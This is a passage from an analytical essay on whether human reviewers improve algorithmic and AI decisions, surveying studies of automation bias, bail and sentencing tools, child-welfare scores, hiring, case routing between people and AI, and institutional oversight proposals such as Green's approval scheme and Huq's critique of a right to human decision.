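Finding out whether a reviewer reduces a system's errors requires comparing the system with and without the reviewer, whereas a hospital testing whether software helps its doctors should compare the doctors with and without the software. Neither figure directly answers the question about oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues come closest when they split the experiments by whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (g = −0.54), and better than either alone where the person was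 better (g = 0.46).

In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which the analysis includes, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone at one task and better at another. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake and identified birds in photographs, and the AI was right 73% of the time at each task. People alone judged 55% of the hotel reviews correctly. With the AI they reached 69%, so they would have misjudged 310 reviews in every 1,000, against 270 for the AI alone. People alone identified 81% of the birds correctly. With the AI they reached 90%, or 100 errors in every 1,000 photographs, against the AI's 270. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who know a task well also know better when to distrust the AI.

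This is a problem for oversight, because organisations often justify adopting a system by saying it outperforms their staff, and those staff are then the least likely to improve on its decisions. But an average score counts every error equally, so a reviewer who adds 40 trivial mistakes and stops one wrongful deportation lowers the system's accuracy and may still reduce the harm. The results also varied so much between experiments that the pooled figure is of little use for predicting what will happen in any one workplace.

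Most of those experiments predate the spread of language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effects because few researchers had tested the AI by itself, so more than nine-tenths of this newer evidence can't show whether a person reduced the AI's errors. They checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage by hand, so some of the agents' mistakes may remain.

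### Little chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the poor results to the design of the experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, first circulated in December 2025, they reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and weren't told afterwards which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included any such feedback. Without it, participants can't find out that the AI is good at hotel reviews and poor at birds.

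When people got feedback, they and the AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). Without feedback, they tended to do slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. The pair then tended to do worse without feedback (g = −0.31) and better with it (g = 0.30), although the gain rests on only 24 effects and could be due to chance.

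None of the 74 papers randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The preprint of the critique is titled *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, while the published version more cautiously calls learning a "promising lever".

In an experiment, reviewers can learn the right answer after every case, but in many real decisions they can't. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns what the defendant would have done if released. Economists call this the selective labels problem. A reviewer may do the job for years and learn only about mistaken approvals and releases.

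### When the advice is wrong

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors and see whether they catch them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, the researchers had deliberately made 12 wrong.

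When the system's suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time and very experienced ones about 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to about 20% and 46%, so even the very experienced radiologists got most of these cases wrong. The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how the same radiologists would have rated the images without a suggestion.

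*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 1,339 Greek teachers each checked a mark instead of a scan. Each teacher received a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were right, so any teacher could work out the fair mark. In the harsh version, four answers were right and the work deserved 8, while in the lenient version, one was right and it deserved 2. The researchers chose at random whether to tell each teacher that a colleague or an algorithm had given the mark.

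A teacher who left the mark unchanged would have been three points from the fair mark. In the harsh version, teachers' final marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the original mark, and 1.59 points if they thought an algorithm had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the algorithm label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. In the lenient version, the gaps were about 1.9 points with the human label and 1.8 with the algorithm label, a difference that chance could easily produce.

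The errors that remained under both labels are larger than the 22% that has attracted attention. Even when the grading was labeled as human and the answers had already been checked for them, teachers gave marks that were nearly half as far from the fair mark as the original 5 in the harsh version, and almost two-thirds as far in the lenient one. Some may have given marks for effort, and they had little at stake because the reward was a 50-cent donation to charity. Even so, comparing human and AI labels can make reviewers look better than they are, because they may be poor at correcting errors under either label.

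The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied a different kind of error, discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much borrowed money to repay. About a third of the professionals decided on their own. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, and the rest saw those of a "fair" model that ignored both.

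The researchers warned participants using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed its advice as often as the others followed the fair model's. The fair model reduced gender bias in the final choices, but not bias by nationality. Before making any choices, the German professionals had tended to say they preferred Germans, and the Italian professionals that they preferred Italians.

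These professionals may have noticed the discrimination and gone along with it. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed, with no reward for fairness. The generic model also looked more accurate than the fair one (about 92% against 85%), though the researchers did not test either on new data. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, these reviewers lacked fitting intentions, and a clearer display of the model's bias would not have given them those intentions.

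### When the advice is good

Reviewers can also fail by ignoring a system that is right. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They varied whether a radiologist saw an AI's estimated probability of disease, and whether she saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. They compared each answer with the averaged opinion of five specialists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.

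The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists did take the AI into account, since their own estimates moved towards its estimates. Their diagnoses were better with the AI when its estimates were very confident and worse when its estimates were uncertain.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines all the evidence correctly. Their model works with odds (a 20% chance of disease is odds of 1 to 4):

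log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reasoner gives full weight to both the AI's estimate (b = 1) and her own reading (d = 1), and counts only what the AI adds to what she already knows. If b is larger than d, the radiologist relies too much on the AI relative to her own reading, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation bias. If b is smaller, she relies on it too little, which they call automation neglect. The radiologists showed automation neglect, and they also treated the AI's estimate and their own reading as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

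A hypothetical case shows how the two mistakes interact. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%. The AI reports evidence that, taken alone, would multiply the odds by six. But the AI is mostly reacting to the same shadow, so its report should multiply her odds by only 1.5, which gives a 27% chance. If she treats the report as entirely new evidence, she arrives at 60%. If she also gives it only half its weight (b = 0.5 and d = 1), she arrives at 38%. Although she has underweighted the AI, her estimate is now further from 27% than it was before she saw the report.

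Agarwal and colleagues show that if radiologists' only mistake were underweighting the AI's predictions, they would still gain something from them. The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. They calculate that most cases would be better left to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, which supports sending only some cases to people.

### Reviewers at work

Unlike laboratory subjects, American judges make decisions that can send people to jail. They have used risk scores for years, and the results have disappointed both the scores' supporters and their critics. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges received a score meant to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers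 found no clear fall in imprisonment or reoffending. One reason was that judges were often lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk.

Whether that was an error depends on the purpose of sentencing. The tool predicted reoffending, but a judge may think a 19-year-old deserves leniency even if he is likely to offend again. Researchers who count every departure from the tool's prediction as a mistake will overstate how badly judges do.

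Bail decisions make a cleaner test because they have a narrower purpose. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, which an average over all the judges would have hidden. They apparently did better because they made more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to dramatic events.

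In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly decided whether a judge would see a risk assessment before setting bail. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025) that seeing the assessment did not make the decisions more accurate, but that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge. Together with the results on the 90%, this suggests that the value of a judge's review depends a good deal on the court, the tool and the judge.

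The best evidence that reviewers can catch a faulty score comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a score from 1 to 20. The fault caused some of the inputs to be miscalculated, so the workers saw wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out what the scores should have been. They reported in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

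The workers did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could tell that some scores did not fit. The finding measures how often they followed the scores and doesn't show that they caught every wrong one. A later study of the same county, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), found that the gap between Black and white children in the rate of investigation would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone, and that workers' decisions reduced it to 9%.

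Recruiters at Jobindex, the Danish job portal, also narrowed a gap between men and women. Kaya and Bogers measured women's chance of selection relative to men's across 58,765 jobs over 27 months. A ratio of 1 means equal chances. In jobs for which recruiters consulted the AI, the ratio was 0.71 among its top candidates, 0.79 among the candidates recruiters contacted from its list, and 0.88 among those they found by searching afterwards. It was 0.81 when recruiters didn't use the AI. A recruiter could improve this ratio without picking the better candidate in any single case. Kaya works for Jobindex.

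### Trust in the wrong places

Some of these reviewers relied on a system too much and others too little, and both groups include radiologists. These results conflict only if people have a general level of trust in machines that is either too high or too low. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment made both mistakes because they had trouble telling good advice from bad. They gained too little from an AI that was more accurate than most of them, and its uncertain predictions misled them.

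Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. A reviewer corrects 200 of the wrong ones but also wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,500 correct ones, which adds 190 errors. The total falls only from 500 to 490, although she caught 40% of the system's mistakes.

Her manager tells her to be more sceptical. She now corrects 300 wrong decisions but wrongly overturns 4% of the correct ones, or 380, and the total number of errors rises to 580. If she had learned to recognise the system's typical mistakes instead, she might have corrected the same 300 and wrongly overturned only 1%, or 95, leaving 295 errors. Warnings about automation bias mostly make reviewers more sceptical, not better at recognising mistakes. The added scepticism can still be worthwhile if the errors she corrects are wrongful refusals and those she adds are small overpayments.

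### Why errors get through

One cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. The Greek teachers started from a 5 and moved part of the way towards the right mark, regardless of who had supposedly given the 5. To counter anchoring, Agarwal and colleagues had reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the machine's in part of their experiment, but found no sign that the order affected the quality of the diagnoses. Recording a judgment first protects it from the machine's influence, but the reviewer still has to decide how much weight to give each judgment.

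Goulas and colleagues think perceived ability explains why a harsh mark carried more weight when it came from an algorithm. In an article on the study, Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says people read strictness in an AI as competence. The evidence for this is weak, because the teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own mark, and on average they rated the human grader as more able than the algorithm in both versions. The article also stresses that teachers who were younger, more educated and more confident with technology deferred most, but the paper describes the differences between these groups as uncertain.

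Workload matters because checking a system's output takes more effort than agreeing with it. Many offices allow reviewers less than ten minutes a case, and ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent about a second on each. At Jobindex, managers tell recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the balance between men and women varied from month to month.

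Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target object. People missed the target 7% of the time when half the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the teachers' experiment all the marks were wrong. A benefits official who checks a system with a 1% error rate will see long runs of correct decisions, so may do worse than either group.

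People can become worse reviewers when the system they review is better. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found signs of this among recruiters and called it "falling asleep at the wheel". According to Kaya and Bogers, experienced recruiters in his experiment benefited from a lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a higher-quality AI.

Fear of blame also pushes reviewers to follow the system. A hotline worker who follows a low score and leaves a child in danger can point to the score, but if she overrides it and turns out to be wrong, she can point only to her own judgment. The same incentive led the Polish managers, who feared scrutiny, to discourage overrides. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews asked for better guidance on when to override, which would also give them something to point to if an override turned out to be wrong.

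Explanations can make an AI system more persuasive without making its errors easier to see. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. These findings are compatible because, when the AI is usually right, following it more often raises people's scores even though they also accept more of its wrong answers.

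### Where reviewers helped

Green concluded from earlier research that people cannot reliably do what oversight policies require of them. Most of these experiments support his conclusion, but the hotline workers, the Danish recruiters and a tenth of the bail judges did better than it suggests, and their working conditions had something in common.

They had information that the system lacked. The hotline workers had heard the call, the recruiters could search a database of more than 180,000 CVs, and the good judges used facts outside the algorithm. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment improved when they saw the clinical history but not when they saw the AI's estimate. By contrast, the Joint Research Centre's professionals saw the same few facts about each applicant that the generic model used. A reviewer who has only the system's inputs must interpret them better than the system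 does to catch its errors. Being able to phone the claimant may let her catch an error even if she is worse than the system at everything else.

Feedback is the condition with the most direct support in the pooled experiments, but it is also the hardest to provide at work. When outcomes are unknown, an employer can partly make up for this by adding cases with known answers to the queue. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags, which also keeps errors from becoming too rare to notice. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), an article by the EU Policy Lab, the unit behind the experiment with hiring and banking professionals, suggests showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

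More time probably helps reviewers too. When Danish recruiters worked without the AI, women's relative chance of selection was 0.69 among the CVs they only viewed and 0.81 among the people they contacted, whom they had usually examined more closely. Kaya and Bogers think the closer examination explains the difference, but they did not vary it experimentally.

Reviewers need the authority to override a system, but authority alone does little to help them catch its errors. The teachers, mammography readers and hiring professionals were all free to reject the advice, yet many of them accepted bad advice. The hotline workers overrode faulty scores even though they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval. Having to justify an override may even have helped by making them think about it, but nobody tested this.

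The pattern comes from comparing very different workplaces, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed one condition at a time. The technology was also older or simpler than what a large deployer could buy in 2026. Agarwal and colleagues used an AI from 2019, the Joint Research Centre trained its models on 528 people, and Goulas and colleagues made up the wrong marks themselves. *AutoAnalysis* covers generative AI but includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to appear well after the models they test.

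None of these experts had to check a 2026 language model's fluent, well-organised justification for a wrong refusal, or the work of an AI agent that had taken dozens of steps before anyone looked. If such models outperform reviewers by a wider margin, the split in the 2024 analysis suggests that reviewers will more often make the results worse. But a caseworker who can find facts missing from the file may be as useful as before if most of the models' remaining errors come from those gaps. An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by giving some reviewers only the model's reasons and letting others also contact the applicant.

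## The case for letting some decisions run without a person

If reviewers often fail to improve a system's decisions, an agency can reasonably ask why it should pay them. Premise 5, that the benefits of oversight exceed its costs, is hardest to defend for a rule that a person must review every decision. Opponents of such a rule argue that where a system is more accurate than the staff, review adds errors and expense, and also delays payments, which harms the people entitled to them.

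### Accuracy, error and delay

Bail became the standard example of the accuracy argument. American judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial partly by predicting what the defendant will do if released, and an algorithm can make the same prediction from past cases. Comparing the two is hard because no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) got around this by using differences in leniency among New York judges who received similar cases. They took defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record, and used the algorithm to choose which of them to jail until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would.

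In their simulation, the algorithm could have cut crime, which here mainly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime. These gains depend on the algorithm's choices taking effect. Angelova and colleagues found that most of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it.

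In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) draws on evidence of this kind to examine what could morally justify such a right, whatever the law says. People choose every system's data and goals, so all machine decisions have some human element. He therefore takes the right to mean human judgment after the system has classified someone, and he finds no general justification for it.

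One of Huq's examples is the American federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court made them advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial disparities. Huq also cites research in which probation officers who overrode a risk tool made its predictions less accurate. The sentencing evidence is weaker support for his argument, because two judges can differ without either being wrong. Huq concedes that nobody can call a disparity unwarranted without a view of what punishment is for.

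Rejecting a good system also does harm. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that found defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to look had a far lower success rate.

Delay matters most to people who need money now. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time needed for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. Software would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would sign or revise. A backlog of 10,000 rulings would then take about 830 hours instead of 30,000. But a referee can hardly read a transcript in five minutes, so much of the time saved may come from no longer properly reviewing each case.

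Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 80,000 of them are entitled to it. The system alone would pay 79,200 of those entitled immediately and wrongly refuse the other 800. Reviewing every claim would correct 300 of those refusals but make the 79,200 wait three weeks for money they were owed. The agency could avoid most of this harm by paying approved claims immediately and reviewing only the 20,800 refusals.

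Huq has doubts about this narrower kind of review too. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Cathy O'Neil writes in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) that one conscientious person looked into the result and found the mistake. Huq objects that reviewers would also hear from people whom the system had rightly refused, and would believe some of them. Whether people appeal may also have more to do with their wealth and education than with the merits of their case. He would rather spend the money on testing and improving the whole system, and tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would require at least sound training data and performance that meets common industry standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarizes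 his position as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

### What the accuracy figures leave out

The claim that a system is more accurate than people depends on what counts as a correct answer. Suppose 1,000 people were entitled to a benefit, but officials wrongly refused 100 of them because they had no written tenancy agreement. A system that repeats those decisions will score 100% against the agency's records, while one that decides every case correctly will score 90%. Bail tools that predict rearrest have a similar problem, because arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

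Huq accepts that machines should not decide when the data are misleading or nobody has a sound measure of what the machines are supposed to predict. His remedy is better data, and a reviewer who reads the same records one at a time seems unlikely to do more. A biased label can therefore undermine the accuracy argument, but that alone doesn't mean a person should review each case.

Individual justice is a more direct reason to involve people. It means deciding each case on its own circumstances, including those that nobody foresaw, and Reuben Binns bases his case for human judgment in ethical decisions on it. A rule might stop the benefit of anyone who misses two appointments without good reason. A programmer can add exceptions for illness and funerals, but a claimant may have missed her appointments because she was hiding from a violent partner who knew where the office was. An official can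 recognise that as a good reason even if nobody had listed it.

Green describes a daily conflict for front-line officials, who are supposed to treat everyone by the same rules and also respond to each person's situation, with no objectively right balance between the two. Giving officials more discretion also makes their decisions less consistent with one another, and that inconsistency is what makes algorithms attractive.

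Huq replies that many laws leave no room for discretion. If the limit is 50 miles an hour, a driver's unusual reasons don't change whether she broke it. Even an open-ended standard, applied to thousands of cases, may settle into predictable rules that software can follow. But he thinks machines are not suited to decisions with an ethical component, so he and Binns disagree mainly about how many decisions have one. Even checking whether someone's income is below a limit can require human judgment, for example if she explains that the money in her account was a loan.

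Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, would keep a person involved in more decisions. They argue that people's bad decisions don't prove machines would do better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

Huq responds to a further objection, that a decision should come from someone who can give reasons for it and be moved by the reasons of the person affected. He points out that governments often act without giving reasons, as when an appeal court declines to hear a case, and that a system's designers have already acted on reasons when they chose its data and goals. He also doubts that meeting an official is always more dignified. A claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger assess her failings, and may prefer a machine that does not judge her. He thinks the demand for human review may be "little more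 than an aesthetic preference" about how people deal with the state.

The designers' reasons can explain why a rule exists, but the designers are not there to hear a claimant explain why it doesn't fit her. Huq answers this part of the objection least well. The objection supports a hearing before someone who has time to listen and authority to change the result, but it does not support every kind of human involvement. A Nevada referee who signs the software's analysis after five minutes sends the claimant reasons that may never have persuaded anybody, and an official who cannot change the result cannot act on the reasons she gives him.

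### One mistake in 10,000

A hypothetical benefits system can separate the value of accuracy from the value of being heard. The system decides 10 million claims a year and allows no appeal. It errs in one case in 10,000, far less often than any official, and all its errors are refusals, so it wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year. Officials who erred in 1% of the same cases would make 100,000 mistakes.

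Anyone who defends this system has to tell the 1,000 that they have no complaint beyond bad luck. Huq comes close to this position, arguing that an error is not by itself a legal or moral wrong and that the question is whether the system was flawed. He notes that criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, which means accepting some wrongful convictions. But convicted people can usually appeal. A claimant who has a document proving the mistake, and can't get anyone to look at it, can complain that the agency could easily have found its error and chose not to, and a low error rate does not answer that complaint.

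Those who would give all the decisions back to officials have a harder case to make. They must tell the additional 99,000 people who receive wrong decisions that dealing with a person was worth it, and someone who cannot pay her rent because an official misread her file is unlikely to agree.

Adding an appeal to an automated system can increase the total number of errors, even when the officials who hear the appeals are careful. Suppose 100,000 refused claimants appeal, including 500 of the 1,000 people the system wronged. The officials correct 400 of those 500 cases, but they also wrongly grant 1% of the other 99,500 appeals, or 995. The total number of errors rises from 1,000 to 1,595.

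A defender of appeals must therefore hold that wrongly refusing a person in need is worse than paying someone who is not entitled. Most people probably believe this about a subsistence benefit, within limits. It is less obvious for bail, where wrongly releasing someone may lead to a violent crime. Huq is right to insist on counting such costs. An individual right to challenge AI decisions can coexist with controls on the whole system, and Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for both in *The Right to Contest AI*.

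The thought experiment also assumes that the agency knows its error rate. Without appeals, it would lose one source of information about its errors, and a random check of 10,000 decisions would find only about one error.

### Sending the hard cases to people

An agency can also let the system decide most cases and send only selected ones to people. In a hypothetical example, a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 600 (6%) wrong. Half of these errors are in the 1,000 cases that are hardest for it. People would get only 150 of those same cases wrong, so having them decide the hard cases would cut total errors to 450 (4.5%), with staff handling only a tenth of the cases.

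In the other 9,000 cases, the system errs about 3.3% of the time. People would have to err less often than that to justify deciding those cases as well.

Choosing the proportion to send is harder in practice, because people may work differently when they see the system's advice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) offers a method for decisions with two possible answers. The AI gives each case a probability, x, that the answer is yes. These probabilities must be calibrated, so that the answer is yes in 80% of the cases given 80%. An AI that picks the likelier answer will then be right with a probability of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

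The designer next measures V(x), how often people are right when they see the probability x. The designer then automates a case if the larger of x and 1 − x exceeds V(x), and otherwise gives it to a person. The main assumption is that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are shown. If so, a designer who has measured V once can predict how well many arrangements would work and doesn't have to test each one.

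Agarwal and colleagues tested this on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at $20. They also saw probabilities from GPT-4o, then a leading language model, which had no internet access. When the AI gave a 50% chance that a statement was true, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a 24% chance, they were right about 73% of the time, but would have been right 76% of the time if they had always answered "false". People did better than the AI only when it gave a probability between about 33% and 69%.

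In September 2024 the researchers tested the resulting designs on about 2,000 new participants. The figure for the AI alone is a calculation.

| Who decides | What people see about the AI's view | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | Not applicable | 73.3% |
| People decide everything | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | One of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
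| People decide everything | The exact probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | Only the average for the cases sent to them | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | The exact probability | 74.9% |

Results were slightly worse when people decided every case with the AI's help than when the AI decided every case alone, and they were best when the cases were divided between people and the AI. Seeing the exact probability made no detectable difference in the cases that went to people. People's main mistake was overconfidence in their own judgment. The researchers estimated that correcting it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the participants' underuse of the AI's advice would have raised it by 0.1.

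The method's main assumption did not hold perfectly. People who saw no probability for individual statements did somewhat better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also easier for people.

The benefit of dividing the work between people and an AI shrinks as the AI improves. The researchers combined their 2024 measurements of people with results from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with internet access. The model alone matched the recorded answers 86.4% of the time. The best division would send 13.9% of statements to people but raise accuracy only to a predicted 86.7%. Even that gain is uncertain, because the recorded answers contain mistakes. When the researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors, the recorded answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

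These participants were members of the public checking statements from an encyclopedia, so an agency would have to measure V for its own staff and decisions.

### Confident mistakes

Sending only uncertain cases to people misses the errors a system makes with high confidence, even if its probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose a system gives each of 10,000 refusals a 97% chance of being correct, and 9,700 of them are. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but all 300 errors could be among 500 claimants who have two part-time jobs and whose income the system counts twice. The system would then be wrong about 60% of this group, despite giving each refusal a 97% chance of being correct.

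Huq considers a similar arrangement, in which only people who narrowly miss a threshold could appeal, and rejects it because reviewers would add errors. Defenders of individual justice have a different reason to object. A person whose record contains somebody else's debts may miss the threshold by a wide margin, so she could not appeal even though she needs to report the mistake.

An agency can reduce this danger by also having people review a random sample of the confident decisions. If it checked 200 of those 10,000 refusals, it would expect to find about six errors. One reviewer who saw all six together could notice that every claimant had two jobs. She would need to have payslips or be able to call the employers, rather than rely on the income figure that the system had counted twice.

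## Oversight by institutions: approval, audit, appeal and the power to stop

A reviewer who notices that every wrongly refused claimant had two jobs has found a fault in the system, but correcting individual files won't fix it. Somebody has to change the software, find the people it has already refused and, if necessary, switch it off. Institutional oversight gives that work to people with authority over the whole system. Premise 4 could hold for this kind of oversight even though many case-by-case reviewers miss errors.

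### What 41 policies asked of reviewers

Green's case for institutional oversight starts with a survey of 41 policy documents, which show what governments were asking of individual reviewers. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Another 14 stress human discretion, for example by reminding judges that they need not follow a risk score. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful", though between them they suggest that a reviewer must be able to override the system, understand it and weigh other information.

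Green thinks all three approaches fail. A nominal reviewer satisfies the first. The other two depend on people overriding the system in the right cases, and most of the research he cites suggests people don't do this.

Green also argues that requiring oversight that people can't provide makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise. When critics pointed to its limitations, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green says officials who expect staff to override an algorithm regularly should improve it or stop using it.

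These examples make the claim plausible, but Green did not compare agencies with and without such requirements, so he can't show that the requirements led anyone to adopt a worse system. The documents he reviewed are not a random sample either, since ten of them concern two controversial kinds of American risk tool.

Green believes the police should not use facial recognition at all, so better reviewers would not fully answer him. If they caught every false match, critics would find that position harder to defend.

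### Justification and public approval

In the first stage of Green's two-stage remedy, an agency would have to justify in writing its plan to use an algorithm. Some uses would be forbidden no matter how accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would have to show how much discretion the decision needs and how far the algorithm can be trusted. That trust would depend on tests of the algorithm's accuracy and fairness for that task, and on public access to its code and training data.

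Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make most or all decisions that need little discretion. People should decide alone if a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If only one of these is true, people should still decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

An agency that wants people and software to work together would have to test the combination before launch. Green suggests starting with members of the public in a laboratory, because such experiments are quick and harm nobody, and then testing the staff who would use the system. The agency would also need a plan for tracking overrides after launch, for example to check whether staff override the system more often for one racial group. Until it had such evidence, everyone should assume human oversight would not work.

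In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency can't use the algorithm without approval. For local agencies, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he proposes the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments and explains how the final rule responds to them, and courts often check whether it did.

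Robodebt would have had trouble at the first stage, because officials would have had to address the government lawyers' warning in their written justification. But they could have repeated in a public report the assurance given to Cabinet that the law did not need to change. Publication would have helped mainly by letting welfare lawyers dispute that claim before the first debt notice went out.

One objection to Green's plan is that it makes agencies justify only the new system. Officials whose decisions vary wildly could carry on without showing that they do any better. Green replies that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform its existing practice in other ways. But his procedure doesn't require that reform, and the delay harms people whom a better system would have helped. He also presents the Cambridge ordinance and notice-and-comment as models to adapt, but gives no evidence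 that either leads agencies to choose better algorithms, even though his own standard for human oversight would require such evidence.

### Testing the reviewers

An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, recommended that providers of high-risk AI systems run randomised controlled trials of whether human oversight works. The trials would be part of the assessment in which a provider has to show, before selling a system, that it meets the Act's requirements. The article also said that if people could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should use it in that form.

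In such a trial, the provider would randomly assign trained reviewers to cases with correct advice, wrong advice or none. It would count how many wrong recommendations they corrected and how many correct ones they overturned. With 200 planted errors spread over many reviewers, a measured catch rate of 50% would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points.

Effective oversight also needs a definition. Gaube and colleagues describe three levels. The least demanding requires only that a person can take over when the system fails. The second requires her to detect wrong outputs and decide whether to override them. The highest requires that she and the system together do better than either alone, which most combinations in the pooled experiments did not achieve. A provider allowed to choose its own standard would probably choose the least demanding.

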